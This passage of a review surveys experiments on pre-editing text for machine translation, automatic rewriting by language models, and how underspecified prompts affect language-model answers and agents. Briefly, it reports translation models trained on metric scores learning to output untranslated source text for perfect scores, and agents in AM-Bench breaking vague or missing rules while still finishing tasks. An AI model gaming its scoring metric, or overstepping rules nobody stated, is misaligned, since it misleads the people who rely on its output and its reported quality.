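| Drop unnecessary verb prefixes | No clear effect | 21 |

The rule on quotation marks did best, fixing 31% of the translations and breaking 2%. One of the German manuals had an instruction to select the option "Software automatisch installieren". Without quotation marks, one system produced "Then select the option software automatically install". With them, it translated the three words as the label of an option, "Install software automatically".

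Banning the passive, which is common advice to technical writers, fixed 8% and broke 13%. One system correctly translated a German passive as "Through this opening, the plug can be connected to the controller". When Marzouk rewrote the German sentence in the active, the system kept too much of the German word order and produced "Through this opening, the plug you can connect to the controller".

The ban on participles did the most damage. It fixed about 18% of the wrong translations and broke about 44% of the right ones. Many of the new errors involved commas. A German sentence about accessories designed specifically for certain loudspeakers was translated, after rewriting, as "Accessories, specially designed for these loudspeakers, are available in our webshop", which implies that everything in the shop fits those loudspeakers. Some of the other harm was a matter of taste. The raters disliked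 "soya milk and lactose-free milk" because it repeats "milk", but its meaning is clear.

Repeating the noun instead of using a pronoun didn't reliably improve translation, though Marzouk, like the researchers in the French nuclear study, tested only one sentence at a time. Some systems translated the repeated noun first as "residue" and then as "remains", which could make a reader wonder whether these were different things.

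### The neural system

Google Translate translated 179 of the 216 sentences (83%) correctly both with and without the rules. This share ranged from 71% to 96% depending on the rule. For the other four systems combined, it works out to about 35%.

The rules could therefore have improved few of the neural translations, at most 37, and they made some of those 37 worse. Errors fell from five to one under the rule on quotation marks and from three to one under the rule on plain verbs. They rose from one to two under the rule to begin conditions with "if", and from four to eight under the ban on participles. Of the 24 sentences tested for that ban, 17 were translated correctly both before and after it was applied. At most four of the other seven were wrong before, so the ban introduced errors into at least three correct translations.

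In *Evaluation of the impact of controlled language on neural machine translation*, Marzouk and Hansen-Schirra (2019) had already compared the five systems on the same material. The rules improved the output of the four older systems but worsened that of the neural system, which was still the best of the five with and without the rules. Marzouk concluded that writers no longer need these rules for neural translation.

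That is well supported for the nine rules and fits the arithmetic of the break-even condition, but the evidence comes from a single experiment. The 2019 and 2021 articles and Marzouk's book on the project, *Sprachkontrolle im Spiegel der Maschinellen Übersetzung* (2022), all report on the same translations, which cover one neural system and one pair of related languages. With 24 sentences per rule, an increase from four errors to eight could easily be chance.

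Marzouk replaced specialist and company-specific terms with common ones before translating, because none of the systems had been trained on the original terms. The results therefore don't show whether a dictionary like STE's helps a neural system.

Marzouk tested all five systems within the same few weeks, so the experiment compares old and new designs but doesn't track any of them over time. The rules were clearly less valuable for the newer designs. It is only an inference that their value kept falling as neural systems improved after 2016, because those systems' break rates may have fallen too. Google Translate's break rate was evidently lower than the pooled 18%, because so many of its translations stayed correct after every rewrite.

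### Why small edits are hard to predict

Miyata and Fujita (2021), in *Understanding Pre-Editing for Black-Box Neural Machine Translation*, repeated their trial-and-error experiment on neural systems. Three professional translators, one for each target language, edited 100 Japanese sentences for translation into English, Chinese and Korean by Google Translate and by TexTra, which had become neural. The original sentence produced a satisfactory translation in only 69 of the 600 cases (about 11%), compared with 571 (95%) after editing.

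This amounts to a fix rate of about 95% and a break rate of zero. No fixed rule comes close. The editors achieved these rates because they read each translation, discarded edits that didn't work, and stopped as soon as the output was good. Even though they were professional translators who knew both languages and could see each result, only 2,443 of their 6,652 recorded edits lay on the path from an original sentence to its best version.

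Miyata and Fujita then compared how much each edit changed the Japanese with how much the translation changed. A strong correlation would let writers judge the risk of an edit by its size. Most of the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.25, so the size of an edit explained only about 2% to 6% of the variation in its effect. Replacing one grammatical particle sometimes drastically changed the wording of the translation. Google's Japanese-to-Korean translation was more predictable, with a correlation of 0.58, probably because the two languages have similar grammar and word order.

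DeepL, a popular commercial translator, gave equally odd results in a more recent test on Spanish. It left out a seven-word clause from a reader's comment when translating a whole text, but translated everything when given only the sentence containing that clause. A writer can't prevent this by following rules for sentences, because the sentence was the same both times.

The successful edits also had little in common with the usual rules. Sentences got longer, from an average of 25 words to between 27 and 29, and their grammar became slightly more complex. Of 897 successful edits classified by strategy, 329 made implied information explicit, and only 88 did the opposite. For example, the editors changed "Nemuro office" to "Nemuro police office" because they knew what the office was. They also replaced "dasu", a verb that can mean "put", "take" or "send", with a narrower verb that the system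 correctly translated as "submit", which is the kind of substitution STE's dictionary is meant to produce.

Splitting sentences made up only 1.5% of the edits. Most of the sentences that the editors split had 60 words or more.

### Recent studies that report gains

Fernández Vivanco and Bustos Gisbert (2025), in *Los lenguajes controlados y su aplicación a la traducción automática*, found that the old rules still helped in Spanish. At the University of Salamanca, they applied 18 rules by hand to an *El País* news article and twelve reader comments from the newspaper's website. DeepL translated the original and edited texts into English in November 2024. Six professional translators scored every segment (roughly a sentence) from 0 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and correctness.

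The reported improvement is 18%, but the calculation counts one point on the scale as 50%, so the gain is about 0.36 points out of 5. Of 52 segments, 32 improved, 13 stayed the same and 7 got worse. Nine of the unchanged segments broke no rule, so nobody had edited them. Of the 43 segments the researchers edited, 74% improved and 16% got worse.

The clearest gain came from a headline about a "dana", a Spanish acronym for the type of storm that had flooded Valencia two weeks earlier. DeepL translated it as "Spain faces another drought just two weeks after Valencia disaster". One of the rules is to spell out acronyms. When the headline used the full term, DeepL described a weather depression, clumsily but correctly, and the accuracy score rose from 0 to 4.2. Three months later, DeepL still translated "dana" in the original headline as "drought".

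This rule makes the text less fluent, and the raters disliked seeing long official names repeated throughout a news story. But a stiff headline does far less harm than one that turns a flood risk into a drought. If nobody will read the output before publication, a rule that reduces reversals of meaning may be worthwhile even when it worsens more sentences than it improves.

Most segments received several edits, so the effect of any single rule is hard to isolate. But six of the segments with large gains had only one edit. Two of these edits spelled out an acronym, two added something the sentence had left implied, one corrected a spelling mistake and one removed a gerund. Two segments with only one edit got worse, and in one of them the edit split a 27-word sentence. The raters also marked down a 25-word sentence that was split into two, each beginning its last clause with "they".

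*The Efficacy of Pre-editing as a Means of Improving NMT Output* (Tsuji, Smith and Okamoto, 2025) compared English translations of reports by university students in Japan. One group had rewritten their Japanese until they were satisfied with DeepL's English, and another had left theirs unedited. The unedited group's translations had more errors that obscured the meaning, including one that put women "among all the stressful household chores". Word-choice errors were about as common in both groups and rarely hindered understanding.

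The direction of this result is believable, but its size is unknown. The groups were 73 students in 2022 and 54 different students in 2023, and DeepL may have changed in between. The students also chose which sentences to submit, and the article doesn't give error counts. As in Miyata and Fujita's experiments, the students who edited watched the output while editing.

In the master's thesis *Suitability of Neural Machine Translation for Producing Linguistically Accessible Text* (University of Geneva, 2021), Kaplan used DeepL to translate French government documents written in Easy-to-Read, a simplified style for people with intellectual disabilities. The style's formatting, including line breaks within sentences, was intended to help human readers, but it obscured where sentences ended. Removing that formatting improved the translations.

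### Why the results disagree

Marzouk and the Salamanca researchers worked with different languages and kinds of text, and their translations differed in initial quality. Each of these factors affects how useful pre-editing is.

Japanese writers often leave out the subject of a sentence because the reader can infer it. English needs one, so the program has to infer it too. An editor who adds the subject supplies information that wasn't in the sentence, which better grammar in the program couldn't replace. In an earlier Japanese-to-English test on subtitles, which Miyata and Fujita summarize, the three kinds of edit that worked were adding implied subjects and objects, adding punctuation, and writing names in English. German sentences nearly always state their subject, so Marzouk's rules had less missing information to restore.

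The type of text matters because some texts contain mistakes. Marzouk's sentences came from published manuals, which professionals had presumably checked. The Salamanca text included comments with misspellings, missing punctuation and unexplained abbreviations, and students wrote the Japanese reports. Correcting such mistakes helped in both 2007 and 2024, on systems of completely different design. Restrictions on text that was already correct, such as the bans on passives and participles, had much weaker support in 2016 and no obvious benefit for neural translation.

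In the Salamanca data, segments with worse initial translations tended to gain more from editing. The 17 segments that gained the most had averaged 3.4 out of 5 before editing, and the seven that got worse had averaged 4.4. This is partly because a segment rated 4.7 has little room to improve, and because some low scores were probably due to chance and would have risen without editing. The break-even condition predicts the rest.

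The studies also used different standards of quality. Miyata and Fujita required a complete translation without grammatical errors, and found that 11% of the original sentences were translated that well before editing. Marzouk's annotators judged only a few words per sentence, and found that Google Translate got at least 83% right. Some of that gap comes from the difference between Japanese and German, and some from the strictness of the test. A team that counts only serious errors will find fewer errors before editing, and so less reason to edit, than a team that counts every awkward phrase.

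Limits on sentence length performed worst across this research, although they are among the most common restrictions in rule sets. Rewriting long sentences ranked last for French at Microsoft and accounted for a tiny share of the successful edits in Japanese. In the comparison by O'Brien and Roturier, the evidence for this rule came from six sentences. In the French nuclear study, a 25-word limit didn't help human readers either. The evidence is better for splitting sentences of 60 words or more.

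DeepL and its competitors have changed since these tests. The Japanese students used DeepL in 2022 and 2023, and the Salamanca researchers used it in late 2024, so even the newest result comes from software that is two years old. Fernández Vivanco and Bustos Gisbert concluded that rules designed for statistical systems need rewriting for neural ones.

Pre-editors can also introduce errors. The Salamanca researchers dropped one segment from their results because their own rewriting had changed its meaning, which makes their figures for harm slightly too low. They noticed the change because the half of the raters who had the original Spanish for comparison scored the segment very differently from the half who had the rewritten version. They also write that accuracy fell in no segment, but it fell in four of the 52 they kept, according to their own scores. A reviewer who checks a translation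 only against the pre-edited text can't catch the pre-editor's mistakes, because the translation matches that text.

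## Experiments in which a model does the pre-editing

The editors of the Japanese sentences had to read every translation, a cost that a company publishing unreviewed output wants to avoid. Researchers have since handed both the editing and the reading to software, in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the source sentence, for example after an instruction to simplify it.
2. A translation system translates both the original and the rewrite.
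3. A quality estimation program scores each translation without a human translation to compare it with.
4. The translation with the higher score goes to the reader.

### Simplifying, paraphrasing and choosing

Ki and Carpuat (2025), in *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, compared 21 ways of rewriting English sentences from a translation competition. The rewriting models included three open language models from 2023 and 2024, all small by current standards. One of them, Tower-Instruct, also did the translating. xCOMET, a neural network, rated the translations from 0 to 1. The table gives its ratings when it also had a human reference translation.

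| Target language | Original text | Simplified | Rewritten "for translation" (best model) | Chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.898 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.922 |
| Russian | 0.868 | 0.891 | 0.884 | 0.899 |
| Chinese | 0.794 | 0.802 | 0.791 | 0.819 |

Plain simplification worked better than asking a model to make the text easier to translate, and choosing between the original and its rewrites by score worked best. In German, the program chose a rewrite over the original in 1,197 of 1,557 cases. The size of the German gain is a little uncertain, because the article gives 0.922 in its main results but 0.915 in its appendix. Choosing by score also helped in Czech (0.655 to 0.718), Hebrew (0.320 to 0.363) and Japanese (0.718 to 0.769), where the translations were worse to begin with.

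Ki and Carpuat also found that simplifying the input worked better than having the same model simplify the finished translation, which left the German score slightly below that of the untouched text (0.894). Because this compares two uses of one small model, it doesn't show that rewriting the input can replace a person who corrects the output.

Some of the gain comes from using xCOMET both to choose between translations and to grade the chosen ones, since picking the higher of two noisy scores raises the average even when the two translations are equally good. Error scores from MetricX, a different scoring program, also improved, but modestly, falling by 3% to 10%.

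Ki and Carpuat also tried seven language pairs in which the source was not English, and those results are more worrying. Choosing by score raised that score in all seven pairs, but quality measured against a human translation fell in three. A company with no human translations to compare against would not have seen the fall. From Hebrew to English, the score rose from 0.582 to 0.639 while quality measured against the human translation fell from 0.556 to 0.514.

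### What an easy rewrite leaves out

Ki and Carpuat measured how well each rewrite kept the original meaning by comparing it with the human translation of the original. Methods that made the text easier to translate tended to preserve less meaning, with correlations of −0.48 for German, −0.66 for Russian and −0.52 for Chinese. Calculating the German correlation from the published average for each method gives almost the same figure, so the correlations seem to compare methods, not individual sentences. Harmless changes of wording also lower the score, so part of the trade-off may not reflect lost meaning.

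A text-editing model instructed to make the English easier to understand raised the ease-of-translation score for German from 0.893 to 0.949, the highest of any method, but lowered the score for preserved meaning from 0.904 to 0.758. The overall quality score was 0.862, lower than that of the unedited text.

The selection rule can't detect this kind of loss, because of what it compares. It uses the rewrite if

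score(rewrite, translation of the rewrite) > score(original, translation of the original)

In an invented example, a model told to simplify "Tighten the bolts to 85 Nm only after the seal has cured" might return "Tighten the bolts to 85 Nm." The translation system handles the shorter instruction easily, so its translation scores close to perfect. The original is harder to translate, and an awkward word for "cured" may lower its score by a few points. The program then selects the version without the condition, and a mechanic tightens the bolts before the seal has cured. Even a flawless quality estimation program would make the same choice, because the shorter instruction was translated correctly.

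Ki and Carpuat's examples of good or more readable rewrites include similar losses. "When I started in summer with those multi-source experiments" became "I began a series of experiments in the summer", and the score rose from 0.858 to a perfect 1.0 even though the rewrite dropped "multi-source". In a sentence about a naval battle, American battleships that "easily outranged" the Japanese artillery became ships that "were too far away". Another rewrite changed the fact that most Roman soldiers never rose beyond *principalis*, a junior post above the ordinary ranks, to a claim that they spent their whole careers in the lowest rank. Its score also rose.

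Changing the left-hand side of the rule to score(original, translation of the rewrite) would at least give the program a chance to notice.

Human raters compared 30 simplified sentences with their originals, three raters to a sentence. They judged that the rewrite fully captured the meaning in 55 of the 90 ratings, mostly in 27, partly in 7 and not at all in 1. Ki and Carpuat conclude that simplification largely preserves meaning, which fairly describes the average. But Tower-Instruct had returned 28% to 30% of the test sentences unchanged, and any of these in the sample could not have lost meaning.

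For unreviewed output, the eight bad ratings matter most. If a rewrite that keeps only part of the meaning counts as a broken output, rewriting breaks about 9% of outputs. Even if it also repaired every existing error, it would reduce the total number of errors only where the baseline error rate was above about 8%. That estimate is rough because it rests on 30 sentences and some of the lost meaning was probably harmless.

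Raters also compared 20 pairs of translations in each language. For German and Chinese, they preferred the translations of the simplified text. For Russian, they found the translations of the original text more fluent and more faithful, although Russian had the largest xCOMET gain from simplification among the first three languages.

### Training the rewriter on the quality of the translation

An instruction such as "simplify" only describes the kind of edit that usually helps. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward*, trained a rewriter on whether its edits actually helped, by reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Their rewriter was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For each training text it produced 64 rewrites, a fixed translation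 model translated them, and xCOMET scored the results. The reward was

score(translation of the rewrite) − score(translation of the original)

so returning the text unchanged earned nothing and a harmful edit lost points.

The training has two safeguards against changed meaning. xCOMET compares each translation with the original text and a human translation, so a dropped condition should lower the score if xCOMET detects it. The second safeguard penalizes the rewriter for moving far from the untrained model's behavior, which is meant to stop it from learning nonsense that happens to score well. Neither safeguard applies after training, when the rewriter runs once on each text and nothing checks its output.

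Lyu and colleagues tested six translation models on 16 language pairs. The table shows the original text's xCOMET score out of 100 and how much it changed after rewriting. All the rewriters had the same instruction, to make the text easier to translate.

| Translation model | Original text | Small rewriter, instructed only | Large rewriter, instructed only | Small rewriter, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
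| Translategemma 27B | 57.45 | −2.58 | −2.10 | +0.45 |
| Gemma4 31B | 51.73 | −1.28 | −0.32 | +0.62 |
| Gemma3 27B | 49.22 | −0.37 | +0.86 | +0.82 |
| Qwen3 30B | 41.25 | −0.28 | +1.00 | +0.96 |
| Qwen3 4B, tuned for translation | 36.12 | −0.10 | +0.73 | +0.28 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.88 | −0.09 | +0.89 | +1.14 |

The third column follows the break-even condition closely. The better the translation model, the more the untrained small rewriter harmed it, without exception. The large rewriter had 235 billion parameters and helped the four weaker translation models, but on this score it harmed the two best. (A separate check with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash as judge found a slight gain for Gemma4 and a slight loss for Translategemma.)

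Training removed the harm, and the remaining gains are about one point or less. The Gemini judge, which was not used in training, also found fewer or milder errors for all six models, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from the rewriter learning to raise xCOMET scores. No people rated the translations.

With the small rewriter, asking for easier translation beat asking for simplification on all six models, which contradicts Ki and Carpuat. The two studies used different texts, and Ki and Carpuat graded translations partly against the simplified source, which may have favored simplification.

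The trained rewriter's edits are closer to proofreading than to simplification. Its output was as long as the source and typically scored 0.69 to 0.85 on a character-level similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The large instructed rewriter scored 0.09 to 0.19, so it replaced nearly all of the text. One test sentence mocked Donald Trump as an "infantilised diaper king" with a button for ordering Diet Coke. Asked to paraphrase it, the large model dropped the insult and added that the button was "a whimsical touch", and the translation model translated the addition as if it were in the source. In the same sentence, the trained rewriter changed one British spelling to American.

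The model's useful edits repaired text that was already broken, the same kind of edit that helped when people did the pre-editing. In a transcript of rambling speech, the Chinese translation of a sentence containing "30 days or whatever" had the English word "whatever" in the middle, and a small change to the phrase fixed this.

None of these experiments used the strongest commercial models as rewriter or translator. The pattern in the table suggests that an instructed rewriter would help such models less, and that it would be even more important for a trained one to leave good text unchanged.

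### When the score is the only check

A person who pre-edits a manual normally knows what it is supposed to mean. In automatic pre-editing, one model rewrites the text, another translates it, and a third scores the results to select which one to publish. If nobody reviews the output, the rewriter adds a second unchecked model, and only the score can keep its mistakes from being published.

Quality estimation can give high scores to bad translations. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked for Chinese translations of an English sentence about safety in gymnastics. xCOMET gave a Korean translation 97.9 out of 100. MetricX, whose scale runs from −25 to a perfect 0, gave −2.05 to a Chinese translation with an added clause about athletes not having to worry. When the team trained translation models on such scores alone, some learned to repeat the source sentence untranslated,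 which received a perfect score. They fixed much of this by also testing whether the output was in the right language and whether each word in the source and the translation had a counterpart in the other. The word test, applied to the original text and the final translation, might also catch a rewriter that drops a clause, though they did not use it for that.

*When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) found that, on social media posts, xCOMET rated 29% of a validation set as good translations when they were poor, often because of cultural errors, and that it scored severe errors higher on average than milder ones. Manuals contain less slang, so the problem is probably smaller there. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that xCOMET and MetricX adequately detected missing subjects and objects. This doesn't help, however,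 if the program compares the translation with a rewrite that has already dropped those subjects and objects.

Lyu and colleagues tested selection correctly, by scoring both translations against the original text. Adding selection to their trained rewriter raised xCOMET by 0.6 points on one translation model and 0.8 on another. Scores from the Gemini judge barely changed, rising slightly on one model and falling slightly on the other. The gain therefore appeared mainly in xCOMET, which was also the metric used to select the translations.

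Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026), Moghe and colleagues found in 2025 that such judges often fail when only the source text shows which of two translations is better. One such case is a fluent translation of a rewrite that dropped a qualifier from the source.

The closest test on instructions is Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, which used farm machinery manuals. Oksanen planted errors in correct translations, such as a removed condition or a "must" weakened to "should", and compared two ways of finding them with the same small language model. In one, the model translated the text back into English for a person to compare with the original. After the model was trained on the manufacturer's manuals, its translation scores rose, but its back-translations hid many of the planted errors, especially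 the weakened obligations. It had learned what such manuals usually contain and filled that in. A rewriter trained on the same manuals could plausibly replace an unusual instruction with a more typical one before translation.

A model that Oksanen trained to read the English and the translation side by side and report differences worked better, detecting most of the planted errors. It was weak on changed units, but a simple program that compares numbers and units caught those. On real Finnish translations, however, most of the model's alerts were false, and Oksanen recommends it only as support for competent human reviewers.

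## Experiments on prompts to language models

A translation program receives the whole text it has to translate, but a prompt to a language model often omits something the answer depends on or leaves it ambiguous. Researchers call such a prompt underspecified. For example, a travel assistant whose instructions never mention visas may plan a trip that the customer can't legally take.

A company can improve the input to a language model by restricting its form, for instance with a fixed layout, or by requiring the writer to supply missing information. In the experiments, restricting the form helped little, while supplying missing information helped a lot. Even with complete input, many errors remained, and in one experiment it led to slightly more wrong answers.

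### A controlled language for prompts

In *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a controlled language for prompts called CNL-P. A CNL-P prompt consists of labeled blocks, in a fixed order, that give the model's role and constraints, the data and variables it will handle, and the steps of the task. A step can depend on a condition, call another program or ask the user for something. Later steps refer to an earlier result by its variable name, where an ordinary prompt might use "it" or "the list above".

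A language model can convert an ordinary prompt into the notation, so users don't have to learn it. A rule checker then looks for mistakes. In one test prompt, a step passed the country code "JP" to a service that accepted only five other countries. The checker caught this, while GPT-4o missed it in repeated attempts. The checker was right on all 47 test cases with planted errors, and GPT-4o was right on 36. The team made the test cases from its own error templates, so the perfect score shows only that the checker finds the kinds of mistake its designers had in mind.

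CNL-P controls the layout of a prompt but places few restrictions on the sentences inside it, because its grammar defines a description as any sequence of words. The checker would accept "Replace the filter", which can mean either putting the same filter back or fitting a new one. It would also accept a prompt that omits an essential condition.

Most of the experiments measured the quality of the prompts but not of the answers. GPT-4o and six people compared CNL-P versions of popular prompts with versions in two simpler templates on qualities such as modularity and readability. The four programmers strongly preferred CNL-P, while the two non-programmers found it harder to read.

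One experiment did measure answers. Five models from 2024 performed six classification tasks with an ordinary prompt, a CNL-P prompt and the two templates. CNL-P did about as well as the ordinary prompt. Xing and colleagues wanted to know whether models could follow the notation without explanation, and the models could. But this is no evidence that CNL-P lowers the error rate, although the researchers promise better answers in the article's summary. The tasks had standard answers and clear instructions, which left the notation little room to improve the results. The researchers didn't test it on ambiguous or incomplete prompts, where a controlled language should help most.

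### Questions with the subject removed

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how missing information affects language models' answers. They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each that left out its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answered both versions, giving 710 responses per version.

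| Outcome | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The full questions led to slightly more wrong answers, as the second row shows, although the last row makes them look much safer. For a service whose output nobody reviews, the second row matters most, because it counts the wrong answers that reach users per hundred requests. A request for clarification also reaches the user but doesn't mislead anyone.

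Judging by the published counts, the extra errors came mainly from questions that a model answered only when the subject was included. In 469 cases a model answered both versions, and the full question corrected 97 wrong answers (about 40% of them) and spoiled 20 right ones (about 9%). In another 229 cases a model answered the full question but had asked for clarification or declined when the subject was missing, and about 106 of those answers were wrong. Completing the questions therefore removed a net 77 wrong answers in the first group and added about 106 in the second.

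Whether clear questions reduce the total number of wrong answers depends on how good the model is. The models answered about two thirds of the incomplete questions, so clear questions give fewer wrong answers overall only if their error rate is below about two thirds of the error rate on answers to incomplete questions. In this study it was three quarters of that rate. The questions were hard, and some came from a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. On ordinary trivia the models got only 18% of the full questions wrong. The models also used little or no step-by-step reasoning, and none were among the strongest commercial ones. Clear questions would probably help a better model more.

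Readers can rarely tell from the wording of an answer that the model guessed. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. A program that screens answers for signs of doubt would miss most of these errors.

The study's two raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and they agreed with each other so well that the usual check on raters didn't reveal the mistake. Sadi and colleagues had to relabel 247 replies. A company could easily make the same mistake, and if it scores only accuracy, it will penalize models that ask for clarification and favor models that guess.

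### Rules that the request leaves out

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using other software. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 tasks, such as setting access permissions on a folder, and made parts of each request vague or removed them. It combined five models with four harnesses, the programs that pass information to a model and run its tools, in 20,160 runs.

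| Request | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Vague rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the rules were vague or missing, agents on average finished the task only 2.1 percentage points less often than with a complete request, but kept the rules 73 points less often. Near-total failure was almost guaranteed when the rules were missing, because Huang and colleagues still scored agents on those rules and had deliberately provided tools that broke them. Vague rules are the fairer test, and with them agents kept the rules 52 points less often.

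An agent without a clear goal usually leaves the job unfinished, which somebody is likely to notice, but one without clear rules finishes the job and delivers something that looks right. A company that monitors only whether jobs finish would see almost no difference between the first and last rows of the table.

The first row is also the best evidence in this literature for input design. When the request stated the rules, agents followed them in 98.7% of runs.

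Letting agents ask questions would help much less with missing rules than with missing goals. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect by replacing the result of every run in which an agent asked for clarification with the average result for the complete request. Success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. With vague or missing rules, compliance rose by only 4.5 points, to about 30%. A technician asks a colleague about a confusing instruction but has no reason to ask about a prohibition that nobody mentioned.

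How often an agent asks for clarification depends partly on the software around it, called a harness. Agents asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents ask questions, which a second model answered as the user. They started from tasks that the agents could do and removed one or two details. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original task at least once in three tries. With two details missing, it solved 38.7% of the tasks when it could not ask questions and 80.6% when it could. These figures exaggerate the effect of a typical omission, because half of the altered tasks were ones that agents had failed every time without the missing detail.

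Pu and colleagues noticed that a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than leaving the detail out, because agents made a confident wrong assumption where a gap might have prompted a question. In AM-Bench, by contrast, missing information lowered success more than vague information did. Much of this conflict disappears when someone answers the agents' questions, since in the AM-Bench estimates agents with a missing goal then did better than agents with a vague one (36.6% against 31.6%).

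### Templates and full specifications

Onagh and Nayebi (2026) compared form and content directly in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked 72 people who had studied software requirements to write a small program with the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One task was to suggest free meeting times from a list of appointments.

The participants worked in three groups of 24. The first group could start at once. The second first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, assumptions and constraints. The third filled in a longer template that also asked for rules that must always hold, things the program must never do, unusual cases and how to break ties. The researchers then ran 33 tests that the participants hadn't seen.

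| | No specification | Short template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests, average out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Tests for omitted constraints that failed | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Tests for rules that must always hold that failed | 93% | 85% | 31% |

The short template reduced failures by 8.7% and the full one by 47.2%. The full template helped because it prompted writers to include things people forget. A layout that mostly reorganizes what the writer would have said anyway does little, which is consistent with CNL-P's lack of effect on accuracy.

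It still left half of the tests for omitted constraints failing, and only one of the 24 people who used it passed all 33 tests. A template can have a field for constraints, but the writer has to think of them. Some of the hidden tests also checked "plausible domain rules" that the task description never stated, so some of the remaining failures may come from disagreement with the researchers about what a sensible program does. The experiment can't distinguish constraints the writer forgot from constraints ChatGPT ignored.

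The difference between the groups was highly significant in a simple comparison. In a model that adjusted for other factors, it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.205), and the estimated reduction ranged from 7% to 76%. The direction of the effect is believable, but "about half" is only a rough estimate of its size.

The full template also led people to underestimate their programs. They expected scores about 22 percentage points too low, while people without a specification, whose programs were worse, expected scores about 23 points too high. Someone who has just listed the ways a program can go wrong is probably less willing to publish its output unchecked.

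### How much to write down

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing everything down prevents errors caused by missing information. They used models from 2024 and early 2025 on three tasks, including travel advice and product descriptions. They drew up 20 requirements for each task and wrote prompts that stated only some of them.

The models met 41% of the unstated requirements almost every time. They did well on format, such as opening with a summary, and badly on requirements that apply only in some cases, such as a weather warning (23%). But an update can make a model stop meeting an unstated requirement without notice, even if the input stays the same. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, it was 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text unless the prompt asked for it.

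Stating every requirement made the prompts longer, and as they grew, the models followed the requirements less reliably, by as much as 19%. Yang and colleagues got better results by stating only the requirements that the model missed on its own, which also shortened the prompts by 43%. Someone has to test the model to find those requirements, and test it again after every update.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how many instructions newer models can follow at once. Each prompt combined 1 to 12 rules that a program could check, such as "use exactly three paragraphs" or "avoid the letter e". GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15 models, followed every rule in fewer than half of its responses once a prompt had seven rules. Twelve of the models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

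Models had trouble following many rules at once mainly because failures on different rules were nearly independent, so the chance of following all of them was roughly the product of the separate chances. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time will follow all of ten rules about 60% of the time. Asking the model to plan first didn't help, and letting it correct itself or try five times raised the number of rules it could follow by only one or two.

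Vasileva's rules are stranger than most business instructions, and the limit has risen from two rules for GPT-5.2 to three for GPT-5.4 Pro and seven for GPT-5.5. Agents in AM-Bench followed nearly all of their rules when the request stated them, which suggests that a few clear prohibitions are much easier to follow than a list of constraints on every sentence.

A third complication is that less precise prompts sometimes work better. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) took two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and made the descriptions worse by using vaguer words, removing one constraint, or adding typing and formatting errors. HumanEval's descriptions are short, averaging 231 characters. LiveCodeBench has long competition problems with explanations, limits and worked examples. The table shows the average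 change across ten models in the share of problems solved, in percentage points.

| Change to the description | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| One constraint removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Long descriptions state the same rule several times, in prose, in a list of limits and in the examples, so removing one copy does little harm. Writers of controlled languages usually try to avoid such repetition, but in a prompt it works as a safeguard.

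Overall results on the long descriptions changed little because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With vaguer words, the average model solved 41 problems it had previously failed and failed 43 it had previously solved. Akli and colleagues attribute the improvements to the removal of misleading cues. In one problem about the shortest way to visit every city on a road network, a stated limit on road length, next to a note to "beware overflow", apparently led a model to a familiar but wrong method. Without the limit, it used the right one.

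This may be true of some problems, but chance explains most of the pattern. Akli and colleagues point to 69 problems that improved in at least two models. If the improvements had fallen at random across the 1,055 problems and ten models, nearly 60 problems would have improved in at least two. A rewording with no systematic effect would also produce the nearly equal numbers of fixes and breaks. The study didn't include a harmless rewording for comparison. Its results are good evidence that rewording a detailed prompt changes many answers, but weak evidence that vagueness is useful.

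### The same wrong reading every time

A common way to detect an ambiguous prompt is to send it several times. If the answers differ, the model has probably found more than one reading, and the system can ask the user which one is right. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, showed how often this method fails. A model may choose the same reading every time, which they call semantic collapse. The answers then agree even if that reading is wrong.

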